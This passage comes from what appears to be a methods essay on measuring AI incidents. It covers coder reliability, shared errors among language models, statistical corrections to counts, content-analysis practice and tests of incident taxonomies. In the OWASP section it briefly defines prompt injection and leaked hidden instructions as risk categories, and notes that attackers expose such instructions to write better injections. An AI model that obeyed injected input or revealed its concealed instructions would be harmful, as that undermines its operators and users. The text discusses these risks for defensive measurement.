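The codebook probably helped, because it gives a fixed order of rules for close calls. For instance, a fake political video is "disinformation" if a campaign, state or named group made or spread it. If nobody has identified the source, a single fake that spreads is "false or misleading information". Coders can apply this rule consistently, but the label depends partly on how far journalists have investigated.

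The distinction between false information and disinformation affects the study's main comparison. The team counts false information as a "system failure" and disinformation as a "social system harm", and found that companies had disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures and 2 percent of social system harms. The same video could move from one group to the other when a reporter traced its source. Only 64 of the 1,901 incidents were classified as disinformation, so this can't explain such a large gap, but it could distort smaller differences.

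### Consistent and shared mistakes

Self-consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when it codes the same case again. In the MIT pilot, which ran each model three times per incident, Opus 4.6 had the highest average at 94 percent and Haiku 4.5 the lowest at 69 percent. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human figure on severity. Consistency is useful because a database shouldn't change when somebody reruns the program, but it isn't evidence of correctness, since a program that answered "AI" to every question about cause would also be perfectly consistent.

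Taking the majority label from several runs has the same limitation. It reduces random variation, but it also makes a mistake more likely when the model is usually wrong. If a model labels an incident correctly in 70 percent of runs, the majority of three runs is right 78 percent of the time. If it labels the incident correctly in 30 percent of runs, the majority is right 22 percent of the time.

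*The AI Model Risk Catalog* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort risks that developers had described. The model classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept the categories it chose at least twice. As a check, they applied their prompt to the MIT AI Risk Repository, where the model matched 83 percent of the human domain codes.

The researchers judged that many of the mismatches were not errors, because the domains overlap. One disputed risk is that someone uses a system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The Repository lists this risk under AI system safety, but GPT-4o chose malicious use. Only one person coded each risk in the Repository, so nobody knows whether a second person would match more or fewer than 83 percent of the codes.

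Using several different models may not be much of a safeguard, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

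*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency to share errors in larger collections of models. It was stronger between related models and between accurate ones. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Exam questions include tempting wrong answers, so the overlap may be smaller for incident reports, although an ambiguous headline could also lead models to the same wrong answer.

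When two models label the same incidents, people commonly check only the cases on which the models disagree, so they miss the errors the models share. Suppose each model mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 incidents, using the 24 MIT subdomains. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong labels, the models will agree on a wrong label about four times. If they fail on the same 1,000 incidents and choose the same wrong label 87 percent of the time, they will agree on 870 wrong labels, and people will review only the remaining 130 mislabeled incidents.

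Allmendinger's two coders are both Anthropic models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement between two people. The comparison with a person is more informative, even though it covers fewer incidents. When models do the coding, the sample for human review should include cases on which they agree.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

A researcher who codes incidents with a language model has to choose the model, prompt and settings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. They compared each result with the one from human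 labels.

Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. In most of these cases, the labels failed to show a real effect. Scattered labeling mistakes would tend to hide effects this way because they blur the difference between two groups. Mistakes that are more common in one group can make a difference appear where none exists.

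Conclusions were least reliable near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70 percent. How the prompt was written mattered little on average, but switching between reasonable models and prompts was often enough to change the result of a particular test. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. A researcher who wanted a certain finding could nearly always get it, and readers would have trouble detecting this.

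These models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. Errors in the human labels may also explain some of the "wrong" conclusions. Better models reduce the problem, but Baumann and colleagues found that even highly accurate models sometimes gave the wrong result. They also found no correlation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion, so high agreement between people doesn't show that a task is safe to hand over to a model.

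A small number of human labels protected well against false findings. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10 percent of tests found an effect that wasn't there, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections can reduce false findings to the intended rate, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

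Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt before seeing the results, and report every combination they try. Maintainers of an incident database could also recode a sample with several models and prompts and publish the range of counts for each category. This would show how much a count depends on the choice of model, but it would not reveal mistakes that all the models share.

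## What coding errors do to counts and trends

Coders who are right about nearly every incident can more than double the count of a rare category. Suppose a database holds 1,600 incidents, of which 32 (2 percent) truly belong to the category. The coders identify 80 percent of these, or about 26, and wrongly add 3 percent of the other 1,568, or about 47. The published count is 73, and only about 35 percent of those incidents belong to the category, even though the coders judged almost 97 percent of all incidents correctly.

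As in the earlier example of a rare harm, most of the mistakes are false alarms from the other incidents, which are the large majority. With the same error rates, a category that truly holds 800 incidents would have a published count of 664. The common category is 25 times as large as the rare one, but its published count is only nine times as large.

### Correcting a count

If the error rates are known, the true share can be recovered with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses sensitivity, the share of true cases that coders catch, and specificity, the share of other cases that they correctly leave out:

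$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0454 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = 0.02$$

The top line removes the expected false alarms from the reported share, and the bottom line scales up what is left to allow for missed cases. The answer is the correct 32 incidents, but it depends heavily on one of the two error rates:

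| Assumed share of true cases caught | Assumed share of others wrongly added | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 32 |
| 70% | 3% | 37 |
| 90% | 3% | 28 |
| 80% | 2% | 52 |
| 80% | 4% | 11 |
| 80% | 5% | −10 |

An error of ten percentage points in the catch rate barely changes the estimated count, but an error of one point in the false-alarm rate changes it by about 20 incidents. To measure a 3 percent false-alarm rate to within half a point, a team would have to check about 4,500 incidents outside the category, nearly three times as many as the database holds.

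*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) includes a medical example with the same weakness. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The data on the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected prevalence would have been about 5.7 percent if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

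A negative result means that the assumed error rates cannot all be right for these data, or that chance has produced an unusually low count. Some researchers replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it corrects a model's judgements of 65,704 pairs of review comments using 164 pairs with known answers. That avoids an impossible number, but it also hides from readers that the error rates may be wrong. The formula also doesn't help when a coder flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a model meant to detect failures reported none, so there was no count to scale up.

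### How a false trend arises

Suppose the next 1,600 incidents again include 32 true cases, but a new model codes them and wrongly counts 1 percent of the other incidents instead of 3 percent. The count drops from 73 to 41, and readers see a 43 percent decline in a harm that hasn't changed. A new coder or a reworded definition can have the same effect. Maintainers can measure how much such a change shifts the count by coding one set of incidents both the old way and the new way, which medical statistics calls bridge coding.

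If the error rates stay constant, coding errors flatten a trend somewhat but don't change its direction. The reported share changes by the true change multiplied by the formula's denominator, here 0.77. But error rates can drift even when the same model codes every year, because the incidents change.

Coding errors could distort the trends that the MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes from its tracker. The share of incidents at the "unacceptable" risk level of the EU AI Act has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4 percent in 2025. Over the same period, systems that generate images, video or voices came to account for around half of reported incidents. If the tracker's model wrongly labels deepfakes "unacceptable" more often than it does other incidents, the reported share would rise even if the true share stayed the same. Several models did badly on this scale in the Initiative's own pilot,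 so the 4 percent could consist largely of mislabeled incidents. The tracker also shows rising shares of intentional and human-caused incidents. Those trends are more believable, because people usually make deepfakes on purpose.

Correcting every year with the same error rates can make the estimated trend less accurate than not correcting at all. Suppose the true share falls from 3 to 2 percent while the false-alarm rate rises from 3 to 5 percent. Someone who applies the first year's error rates to both years will report a rise from 3 to 4.5 percent.

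*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data, where language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's, where 1 would mean the grades carried no information. Using a single correction for both gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each group, which for a trend requires human-checked incidents from every period.

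### Weakened and invented links

Errors also affect tables that relate one code to another, such as cause to harm. Suppose that AI caused 500 incidents and humans caused 500, and that fraud occurs in 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. If coders get the cause wrong in 20 percent of incidents, regardless of the harm, the table will show fraud rates of 26 and 14 percent. The link is still visible, but the difference has shrunk from 20 points to 12.

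If coders' mistakes about the cause of an incident depend on the type of harm, they can create a link between cause and harm where none exists. Suppose fraud occurs in 20 percent of 500 AI-caused incidents and 20 percent of 500 human-caused ones. Coders assume that fraud needs a human culprit, so they record "human" as the cause of 30 of the 100 AI-caused frauds, but make no other mistakes. The table will then show fraud in about 15 percent of AI-caused incidents and 25 percent of human-caused ones. This difference is statistically significant, even though the coders recorded the correct cause for 97 percent of incidents.

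Errors of this kind are likely when one coder assigns both codes after one reading, as the model in the early MIT pipeline did. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90 percent accurate, but 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

### The precedent of preventable deaths

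Medical researchers faced this problem when they tried to count hospital deaths that better care would have prevented. Doctors who rate from a patient's records how preventable the death was often disagree. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer argued that this disagreement inflates the estimates. Their reviewers' ratings implied that about 6 percent of deaths were preventable. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports that this figure fell drastically once Hayward and Hofer had adjusted for unreliable ratings and left out patients who would probably have died within three months anyway. Leaving out those patients changes what is counted, so reviewer error doesn't explain the whole drop.

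The inflation comes from using a cut-off. Suppose a death counts as preventable when its rating is above 50 out of 100. A death that most doctors would rate at 30 will occasionally get a 60, and one that most would rate at 70 will occasionally get a 40. Far more deaths belong below the cut-off than above it, so more cross it upwards than downwards.

Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) estimated the size of the effect by simulation. Classifying each death by the majority view of three reviewers could give a total 50 to 100 percent higher than a reliable measure, such as one based on 50 reviewers per death. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20 percent and reliability is low to moderate. Most categories of AI incident have rates below 20 percent. How much a majority vote helps depends on how bad the errors are. In the opening example, if three coders made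 independent mistakes, their majority vote would give a count of 33, which is almost exactly right.

A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) objected that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have wanted to show that care was better than people thought. Adjusting for disagreement among the reviewers would not remove a bias they shared. The commentary also noted that Hayward and Hofer's 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in an earlier study. But both studies relied on doctors' judgements of records, so both figures could be inflated in the same way.

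### Testing the OWASP ranking against 6,639 incidents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. The 2026 edition came out in August. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert votes behind the list with recorded incidents. Lambros and Wilson are members of the group that produces the list.

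Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each labelled 6,639 incidents, 6,297 from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Each model assigned every incident to one of 20 candidate risks or marked it as out of scope. An incident was in the "agree" tier if all three models chose the same label, "split" if two did, and "disagree" if all three differed.

Human checks showed that label accuracy varied widely. For prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, 93 percent of the labels were correct. For hidden context exposure, in which a system's concealed instructions leak, 31 percent were correct, because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection. For weaknesses in the numerical stores that applications use to look up text, 13 percent were correct, and the models often confused these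 incidents with poisoned training data. A deepfake spreading political lies could fit three categories: misinformation, weaponised abuse, and attacks that use images or sound to get past safeguards.

Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts. In simplified form, the correction multiplies a count by the share of its labels that are right, then divides the result by the share of true cases the models found. For example, if 100 incidents carry a label that is right 13 percent of the time, and the models find half of the true cases, the corrected count is 26. The full statistical model treats both shares as uncertain and gives a range of plausible ranks for each risk.

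| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank from incidents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Tool interface exploitation | 7 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 (3 to 15) |

These are the five largest disagreements. Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20 over the 17 risks that could be compared, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. It may rank low because companies defend against it so actively that few successful attacks become public.

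The high rank of misinformation is doubtful because it depends mainly on the AIAAIC reports, for which nobody checked how many labels were right. For 16 of the 20 risks, nobody measured how many true cases the labeling models missed in those reports either, so the statistical model used an assumed detection rate of roughly 1 percent. At that rate, each correct label stands for about 100 incidents.

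Both rankings put sensitive information disclosure near the top and three minor risks near the bottom. Lambros and Wilson combined the two rankings, giving the votes three times the weight of the incidents. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure were in the top three in at least 95 percent of simulations. Excessive agency, supply chain and data poisoning formed a middle group, followed by unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources). The data did not support any particular order for the remaining four, although the published list ranks them.

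Relabelling with four models did not change the order of the experts' ranking, so Lambros and Wilson call it robust. This support is weaker than it seems because three of the four models were the ones that had voted originally, and all four date from 2025 or earlier. The combined ranking also stays stable because it gives the votes heavy weight, and the votes alone determined the places of three of the ten risks.

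The reference labels are another weakness, because one reviewer, an author of the study, made the final decision on all 1,200 human-checked incidents and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. About 38 percent of the 1,200 belonged to no category, yet the paper states that the classifier behind the ranking never used "out of scope". A correction can't fix this kind of error because it has no "out of scope" labels to use. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the 2,394 incidents the paper elsewhere counts as out of scope.

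### Adding a random human-coded sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. For a count, it works like this:

1. A model codes all 1,600 incidents and flags 73, or 4.5 percent.
2. People code a random 300. They find 6 true cases, while the model flagged 14 of the same 300.
3. The model's excess is 8 in 300, or 2.7 percent.
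4. Subtracting this from 4.5 percent leaves about 1.9 percent, or 30 incidents.

The result is right on average however bad the model is, but it can be imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for several corrections. Applied to the rare category with 300 human codes, they give these approximate 95 percent margins around the true count of 32:

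| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen formula | ±48 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±37 |
| The 300 human codes alone | ±25 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight on the model | ±22 |

For this category, two of the corrections are worse than ignoring the model's labels. The tuned version gives those labels only as much weight as their accuracy justifies, but the gain is still small.

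A better choice of incidents to check helps much more. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues, lets researchers check some incidents more often than others, provided that they know each incident's probability of selection and that none is zero. A second model, trained on the human codes, predicts the right code $\hat g_i$ for every incident. Each incident then gets a corrected value

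$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the human code, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the incident and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selection. Researchers add up these values for a count or use them in a regression to study links between cause and harm.

With the same 300 checks, people could code all 73 flagged incidents and a random 227 of the 1,527 others. They would confirm about 26 true cases among the flagged incidents and find perhaps one in the random sample, which would represent about seven among all 1,527. The estimate would still be about 32, but the margin of error would narrow to roughly ±12.

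Both methods fail if the human sample doesn't represent the incidents being counted. Editors who check only famous cases don't know how likely each incident was to be selected, and a sample from 2024 can't be used to correct a model's mistakes on incidents from 2026. Both methods also depend on the human codes being right. If people catch 90 percent of true cases and wrongly add 1 percent of the others, the corrected count will settle at about 44 instead of 32, however many incidents they code.

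Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, correct for errors in human coding by having an expert decide the right codes for a random part of the human-coded sample. They use the expert's decisions to correct the human codes, then use the human codes to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's decisions alone, when the human codes contained useful information. The result still cannot be more valid than the expert's judgement.

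### Estimating error rates without a known answer

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each coder's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It needs several coders, usually at least three, who have coded the same incidents:

1. Start with a guess at each incident's true category, such as the majority label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how common each category is and how often each coder gives each label to incidents in it.
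3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each incident belongs to each category, so that more accurate coders count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the calculation for language models and recommends it when the models have different systematic biases. For step 3, suppose three coders each have the error rates from the opening example, and two of them say that an incident belongs in the rare category. The weight for "yes" is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, and the weight for "no" is 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.97, so the probability that the incident belongs in the category is 75 percent.

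Multiplying the rates is valid only if the coders err independently. If the two who said yes are versions of the same model and always give the same answer, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 10 percent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar case in which the method chooses the wrong label even when it has every model's true error rates. Language models often share mistakes, so this is a serious problem for incident coding.

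Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without any assumption about how errors are related, the models' labels alone are compatible with any true share from 0 to 100 percent. Outside evidence on accuracy narrows the range. If a separate check shows that the coding catches at least 80 percent of true cases and correctly leaves out at least 97 percent of the others, their bounds put the true count between about 25 and 91 for a published count of 73.

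*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes the independence assumption. Its method allows models to share mistakes if measured features of the text, such as its difficulty, explain why. Egami and Shin advise using models from different families and varying the prompts at random, and they provide a test of the assumption that requires more than three coders. The method still fails if the models share a misunderstanding that the measured features don't capture.

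The method can also find a real pattern that isn't the category the researchers wanted. Kobewka and colleagues had four doctors rate each of 480 hospital deaths, then sorted the deaths into two groups using latent class analysis, which rests on the same idea. The analysis put 8.4 percent of the deaths in a group the team called "possibly preventable", although only 2.6 percent of the ratings were above 50 on the 100-point scale. Any one doctor still had a 50 percent chance of rating a death in this group in the lowest quarter of the scale. The team concluded that only some of these deaths were truly preventable and could not tell how many.

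## Methods from communication research

Statistical corrections can remove a model's mistakes from a count, but the corrected count still depends on the quality of the human codes. Communication researchers have worked since the 1950s on producing codes that a stranger could reproduce. Their method, content analysis, uses written rules to sort messages such as news stories, advertisements and posts into categories. People who code AI incidents also work mostly from news stories, so much of the procedure applies to their work.

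### From the unit to a frozen codebook

Researchers first define the unit, the thing that receives one set of codes. If one coder treats the Kenwood High School handcuffing as a single case and another treats each of the thirty or more articles about it as a case, nobody can compare their answers. Editors at the AI Incident Database avoid this by giving each event one incident number. Coders also need the same reports up to the same date. A coder who stopped reading a week after the handcuffing would have missed the school district's timeline.

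Coders see only the cases that a search has found, so careful coding cannot recover the ones it missed. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, describe a search for the names of three African countries that returned 7,454 *New York Times* stories, 91 percent of which were mainly about something else. They recommend measuring how many results are relevant and how many relevant stories the search finds, then correcting the total as Lambros and Wilson corrected their counts. This method would also work for incidents that a database collects by keyword.

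The codebook should include rules for borderline cases before coding starts, because otherwise each coder sets their own threshold. Hoffmann and Frase advise anyone who adapts the CSET framework to include edge cases, such as whether a scraped knee counts as harm to physical health, which it does in CSET's own version.

Rules are easier to write for what a report states outright, such as whether police handcuffed someone, than for what a coder has to infer, such as whether a company was careless. Lacy and colleagues accept that inference is harder but hold it to the same standard. In several of their studies, coders judged whether coverage was favourable or unfavourable, a typical inference of this kind, and reliability exceeded 0.80.

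Training checks that coders understand the rules in the same way. But coders who discuss examples during training can also develop shared habits that aren't written in the codebook. Whoever runs the training should add each decision about how to apply the rules to the codebook.

In a pilot, coders independently classify a few dozen cases, including hard ones, and the researchers then rewrite the definitions that caused most of the disagreements. They can't use the agreement score from the pilot as the final result, because they have fitted the codebook to those cases.

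When the revisions are finished, the researchers freeze the codebook, because changing the wording halfway through the coding could create a false trend. Maintainers of an incident database can't keep one codebook forever, but they can number each version and use bridge coding whenever they change it. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes how the US standards agency annotates conversations with AI applications, a process that includes continuously documenting such changes.

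### Fresh cases and outside coders

According to Lacy and colleagues, a reliability test mainly tests the coding instructions, not the coders. The final test therefore needs coders who didn't write the codebook, working alone on a random sample of cases not used in the pilot.

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) note in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* that some methodologists object for this reason to researchers coding their own data. The objection applies to most of the high scores for AI incidents.

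Researchers should report the reliability score for each variable separately, because an average can hide a low one, as it did for Wei and Zhou's recruitment cases. Lombard and colleagues cite a review of 128 articles on consumer research, of which 36 percent gave only an overall figure and 31 percent gave none.

If the score is good, researchers can divide the remaining cases among coders and have each case coded once. But coders' standards can drift over time. Someone who has read fifty reports of deepfake scams may stop recording the milder ones as harmful. If the coding takes months, each coder should recode some early cases without seeing their old answers.

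Communication researchers have often failed to follow their own standard. A review of 163 content analyses of news from 1988 to 1993, cited by Lombard and colleagues, found that more than 80 percent didn't mention coder training and about half didn't address reliability. Reporting improved over time, but Lacy and colleagues write that many articles still fell short in 2010. The procedure is also supported more by reasoning than by experiments. Lacy and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive minimum for reliability and call for research on how it affects the validity of conclusions.

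### What a consensus label can hide

Discussion can correct slips but cannot raise reliability, because reliability depends on what people choose on their own. Discussion can also hide one person's influence.

Suppose two coders disagree on 40 of 150 incidents, and they resolve 36 of the 40 by adopting the more senior coder's choice. The consensus labels then match that coder's original choices on 146 incidents. Readers would think the labels reflected the combined judgement of two people, but the second coder changed only four of them.

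Researchers can detect this by recording whose choice prevailed each time. If both coders were equally likely to prevail, a split of 27 to 13 or wider would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The senior coder may have been right more often, so an uneven split doesn't prove undue influence. The record should also include the reason for each change. "The police report names the operator" is a good reason to change a label, while "she knows this area better" suggests that the coder deferred to rank. A third person who sees both choices without the coders' names can settle the remaining cases.

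### CSET's small questions

CSET followed much of this procedure when developing its taxonomy. It spent a year annotating about 100 incidents as a long pilot before settling on the framework. According to CSET (2023), it developed the taxonomy and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the questions that annotators answered. Eight concern the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects. Others cover the four elements that CSET requires for an AI harm. Annotators answer most of these with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and consider each one separately. For example, they must ignore whether AI was involved when they judge whether tangible harm occurred. They rate the level of AI harm only after answering these questions.

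Asking annotators several narrow questions reveals disagreements that one broad question would hide. For example, two annotators may both decide that an incident isn't an AI harm, one because the software was ordinary automation and the other because nobody was hurt.

A judgement split into several questions can still be unreliable overall. If two annotators agree on each of four questions 95 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent across questions, they will agree on all four for only 81 percent of incidents. Paeth and colleagues write that CSET's questions reduced variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

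Disagreement on these questions would affect some counts more than others. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 law enforcement incidents meet CSET's definition of AI harm, but only 6 of 15 education incidents do. A slightly more generous annotator could double the education count to 12 but could raise the law enforcement count only to 16.

Two CSET annotators classified every incident independently, and other people then reviewed their work. The database has separate sets of labels for individual annotators, including one under *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so an outside researcher could calculate the missing agreement scores. They would first need to check whether annotators changed their answers during review, because such changes would inflate agreement.

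A test with outside coders might also have caught a drafting error. One question is whether developers tested the system in operational conditions. Under its definition, annotators should answer "yes" if the test took place in *controlled* conditions, but they should also answer "no" in that case. An outsider with only the written definition would have to guess, while CSET's annotators probably knew what the question meant, and at least two of them had helped to write the annotation guide.

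### Nine rounds at AIAAIC

More than 25 volunteers developed AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, which has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group tested it. Between February and April 2024, members made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds. Software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident and diagrammed how the annotators had differed. The group then revised the definitions and started another round.

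The pilot is well organised, but the paper doesn't report the alpha values. Abercrombie and colleagues treated average alpha as a measure of progress, expecting it to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. But alpha could also rise because volunteers learned how the others think. The group could separate the two explanations by giving one set of newcomers the original definitions and another the revised ones, then having both classify the same incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group has tested the taxonomy.

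An alpha for each incident shows which incidents are hard to classify, but users of the counts need to know which *harms* are hard to classify. That requires a score for each harm across many incidents, and 39 incidents are too few for 69 harms because many of the harms would appear once or not at all.

### When disagreement is information

Some researchers object to the aim of getting coders to agree, because people differ in what they consider harmful and a single label hides this. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments from people who had rated the safety of AI-generated images. The raters often gave moral and emotional reasons for their judgements, whereas developers tend to rely on predefined categories. If most coders see no harm in an image but members of the group it depicts do, a majority label leaves out the view of the people most affected.

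This is a good reason to keep every coder's answer. The work on definitions is still necessary, because a vague definition also makes people disagree, and that disagreement is not evidence about their values.

*HarmPot* (2024), a study of social media posts in India, shows why researchers should clarify their guidelines before treating disagreement as differences of perspective. Three annotators rated how likely each post was to cause physical or sexual violence, on a scale from 0 to 3. Agreement on about 500 posts was only 0.25. The researchers then clarified the guidelines, merged some categories and added others, and agreement rose to 0.53 in the next round. This means disagreement fell from 75 to 47 percent of the level expected by chance. If the researchers had stopped after the first round and treated all the disagreement as differences of perspective, they would have been wrong about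 more than a third of it.

Clearer guidelines are a likelier main cause of the improvement than merged categories. The researchers combined race, ethnicity and nationality into "descent", but these categories describe who a post mentions, and the agreement score was for the level of potential harm. Practice may also have helped, and the researchers don't say whether the second round used new posts.

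The researchers then held focus groups with the annotators, judged most of the remaining disagreements reasonable and decided to publish each person's ratings. They were right to do this in that order, although agreement of 0.53 is still low. Outsiders also can't check which disagreements were reasonable without seeing the reasons.

Having coders classify the same items again a month later can help to distinguish vagueness from a real difference in values. A coder who holds a firm view will usually give the same answer, while one who is unsure what the question means may not. Someone who has consistently misread the definition will also repeat their answer, so coders should explain a sample of their choices. If two coders describe the rule identically and still disagree about whether embarrassment is a harm, redrafting the codebook further won't help unless the new draft imposes a decision.

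### A design for testing the MIT harm scale

The severity scale in the MIT tracker is a good candidate for a full test because people already use its output, and the ten-incident pilot found poor agreement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. In the test, coders should record whether the reports describe each type of harm and, if so, how severe it was. Otherwise most of the ratings will be for absent harms.

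The researchers use up to three pilot batches of 40 incidents each, chosen to include rare harms and difficult cases. They then freeze the codebook and draw 300 of the remaining incidents at random. That is enough, by the formula for kappa, to estimate a score of 0.80 to within 0.10 for any harm present in at least 14 percent of the sample. For one rare but serious harm, such as child sexual exploitation, they add 50 incidents flagged by the tracker's model and weight the results to account for the addition.

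Three coders who did not work on the codebook or the pilot each classify all 350 incidents. They should resemble the people who will reuse the data, for example a policy analyst, a journalist and an engineer. They train on 20 of the pilot incidents, using only the written codebook, and then work alone from identical packets of reports. At 15 minutes per incident, the test takes about 260 hours across the three coders.

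One of the codebook's authors also codes 100 of the random incidents, but these codes don't count towards the score. If the outsiders agree with each other but not with the author, the definitions are clear but don't express what the author meant.

**Reporting.** The table shows invented results for four harms in the random sample. "Epistemic" harm here means damage to people's ability to know what is true. Agreement is the average for the three pairs of coders.

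| Harm | Yes from all three | Yes from at least one | Agreement | Alpha (95% interval) | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 60 | 74 | 97% | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.96) | Count |
| Financial | 36 | 53 | 96% | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | Count |
| Epistemic | 45 | 80 | 92% | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.84) | Provisional count |
| Psychological | 40 | 100 | 87% | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.70) | Range only |

The researchers set the rule for the last column before the test. They publish a count if alpha is at least 0.80 and the lower end of its interval is at least 0.667. If alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80, they call the count provisional and explain why it is still worth using. If alpha is below 0.667, they publish only the range.

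The researchers should calculate separate scores for severity, using the version of alpha for ordered categories. If they include only incidents where all three coders found the harm, each score will be based on 36 to 60 incidents and have a wide interval.

The researchers stop revising the codebook after three pilot batches, even if some definitions are still weak. The coders then finish the whole test sample regardless of early results, and each version of the codebook gets one test. Without this limit, a team could keep testing until it got a lucky score. Suppose the true alpha is 0.75 and each test uses 150 incidents, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. A single test has roughly a one in six chance of reaching 0.80, but five tests have about a 60 percent chance of reaching it at least once. If the researchers revise the codebook after a failed test, they need a new sample and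 should publish both scores.

In the invented results, the coders disagreed about whether 60 incidents involved psychological harm, and in 35 of these only one coder said yes. The researchers should ask the coders for their reasons and have them recode some of the 60 a month later. If the coders were unsure whether a report must mention distress, a rule on this could resolve many of the disagreements, and the researchers can test it on new incidents. If the coders understood the definition and give the same answers again, the researchers should publish the range of 40 to 100.

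## Methods from medical coding

Clinical coders, like people who classify AI incidents, read an account that somebody else wrote and choose a category from a long list. Medicine has worked this way for more than a century, so researchers have measured how well coders agree and how changing the categories affects the counts.

### From a patient's record to a code

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began in 1893 as a list of 179 causes of death. Countries use it for death statistics, and hospitals use longer national versions for research and billing.

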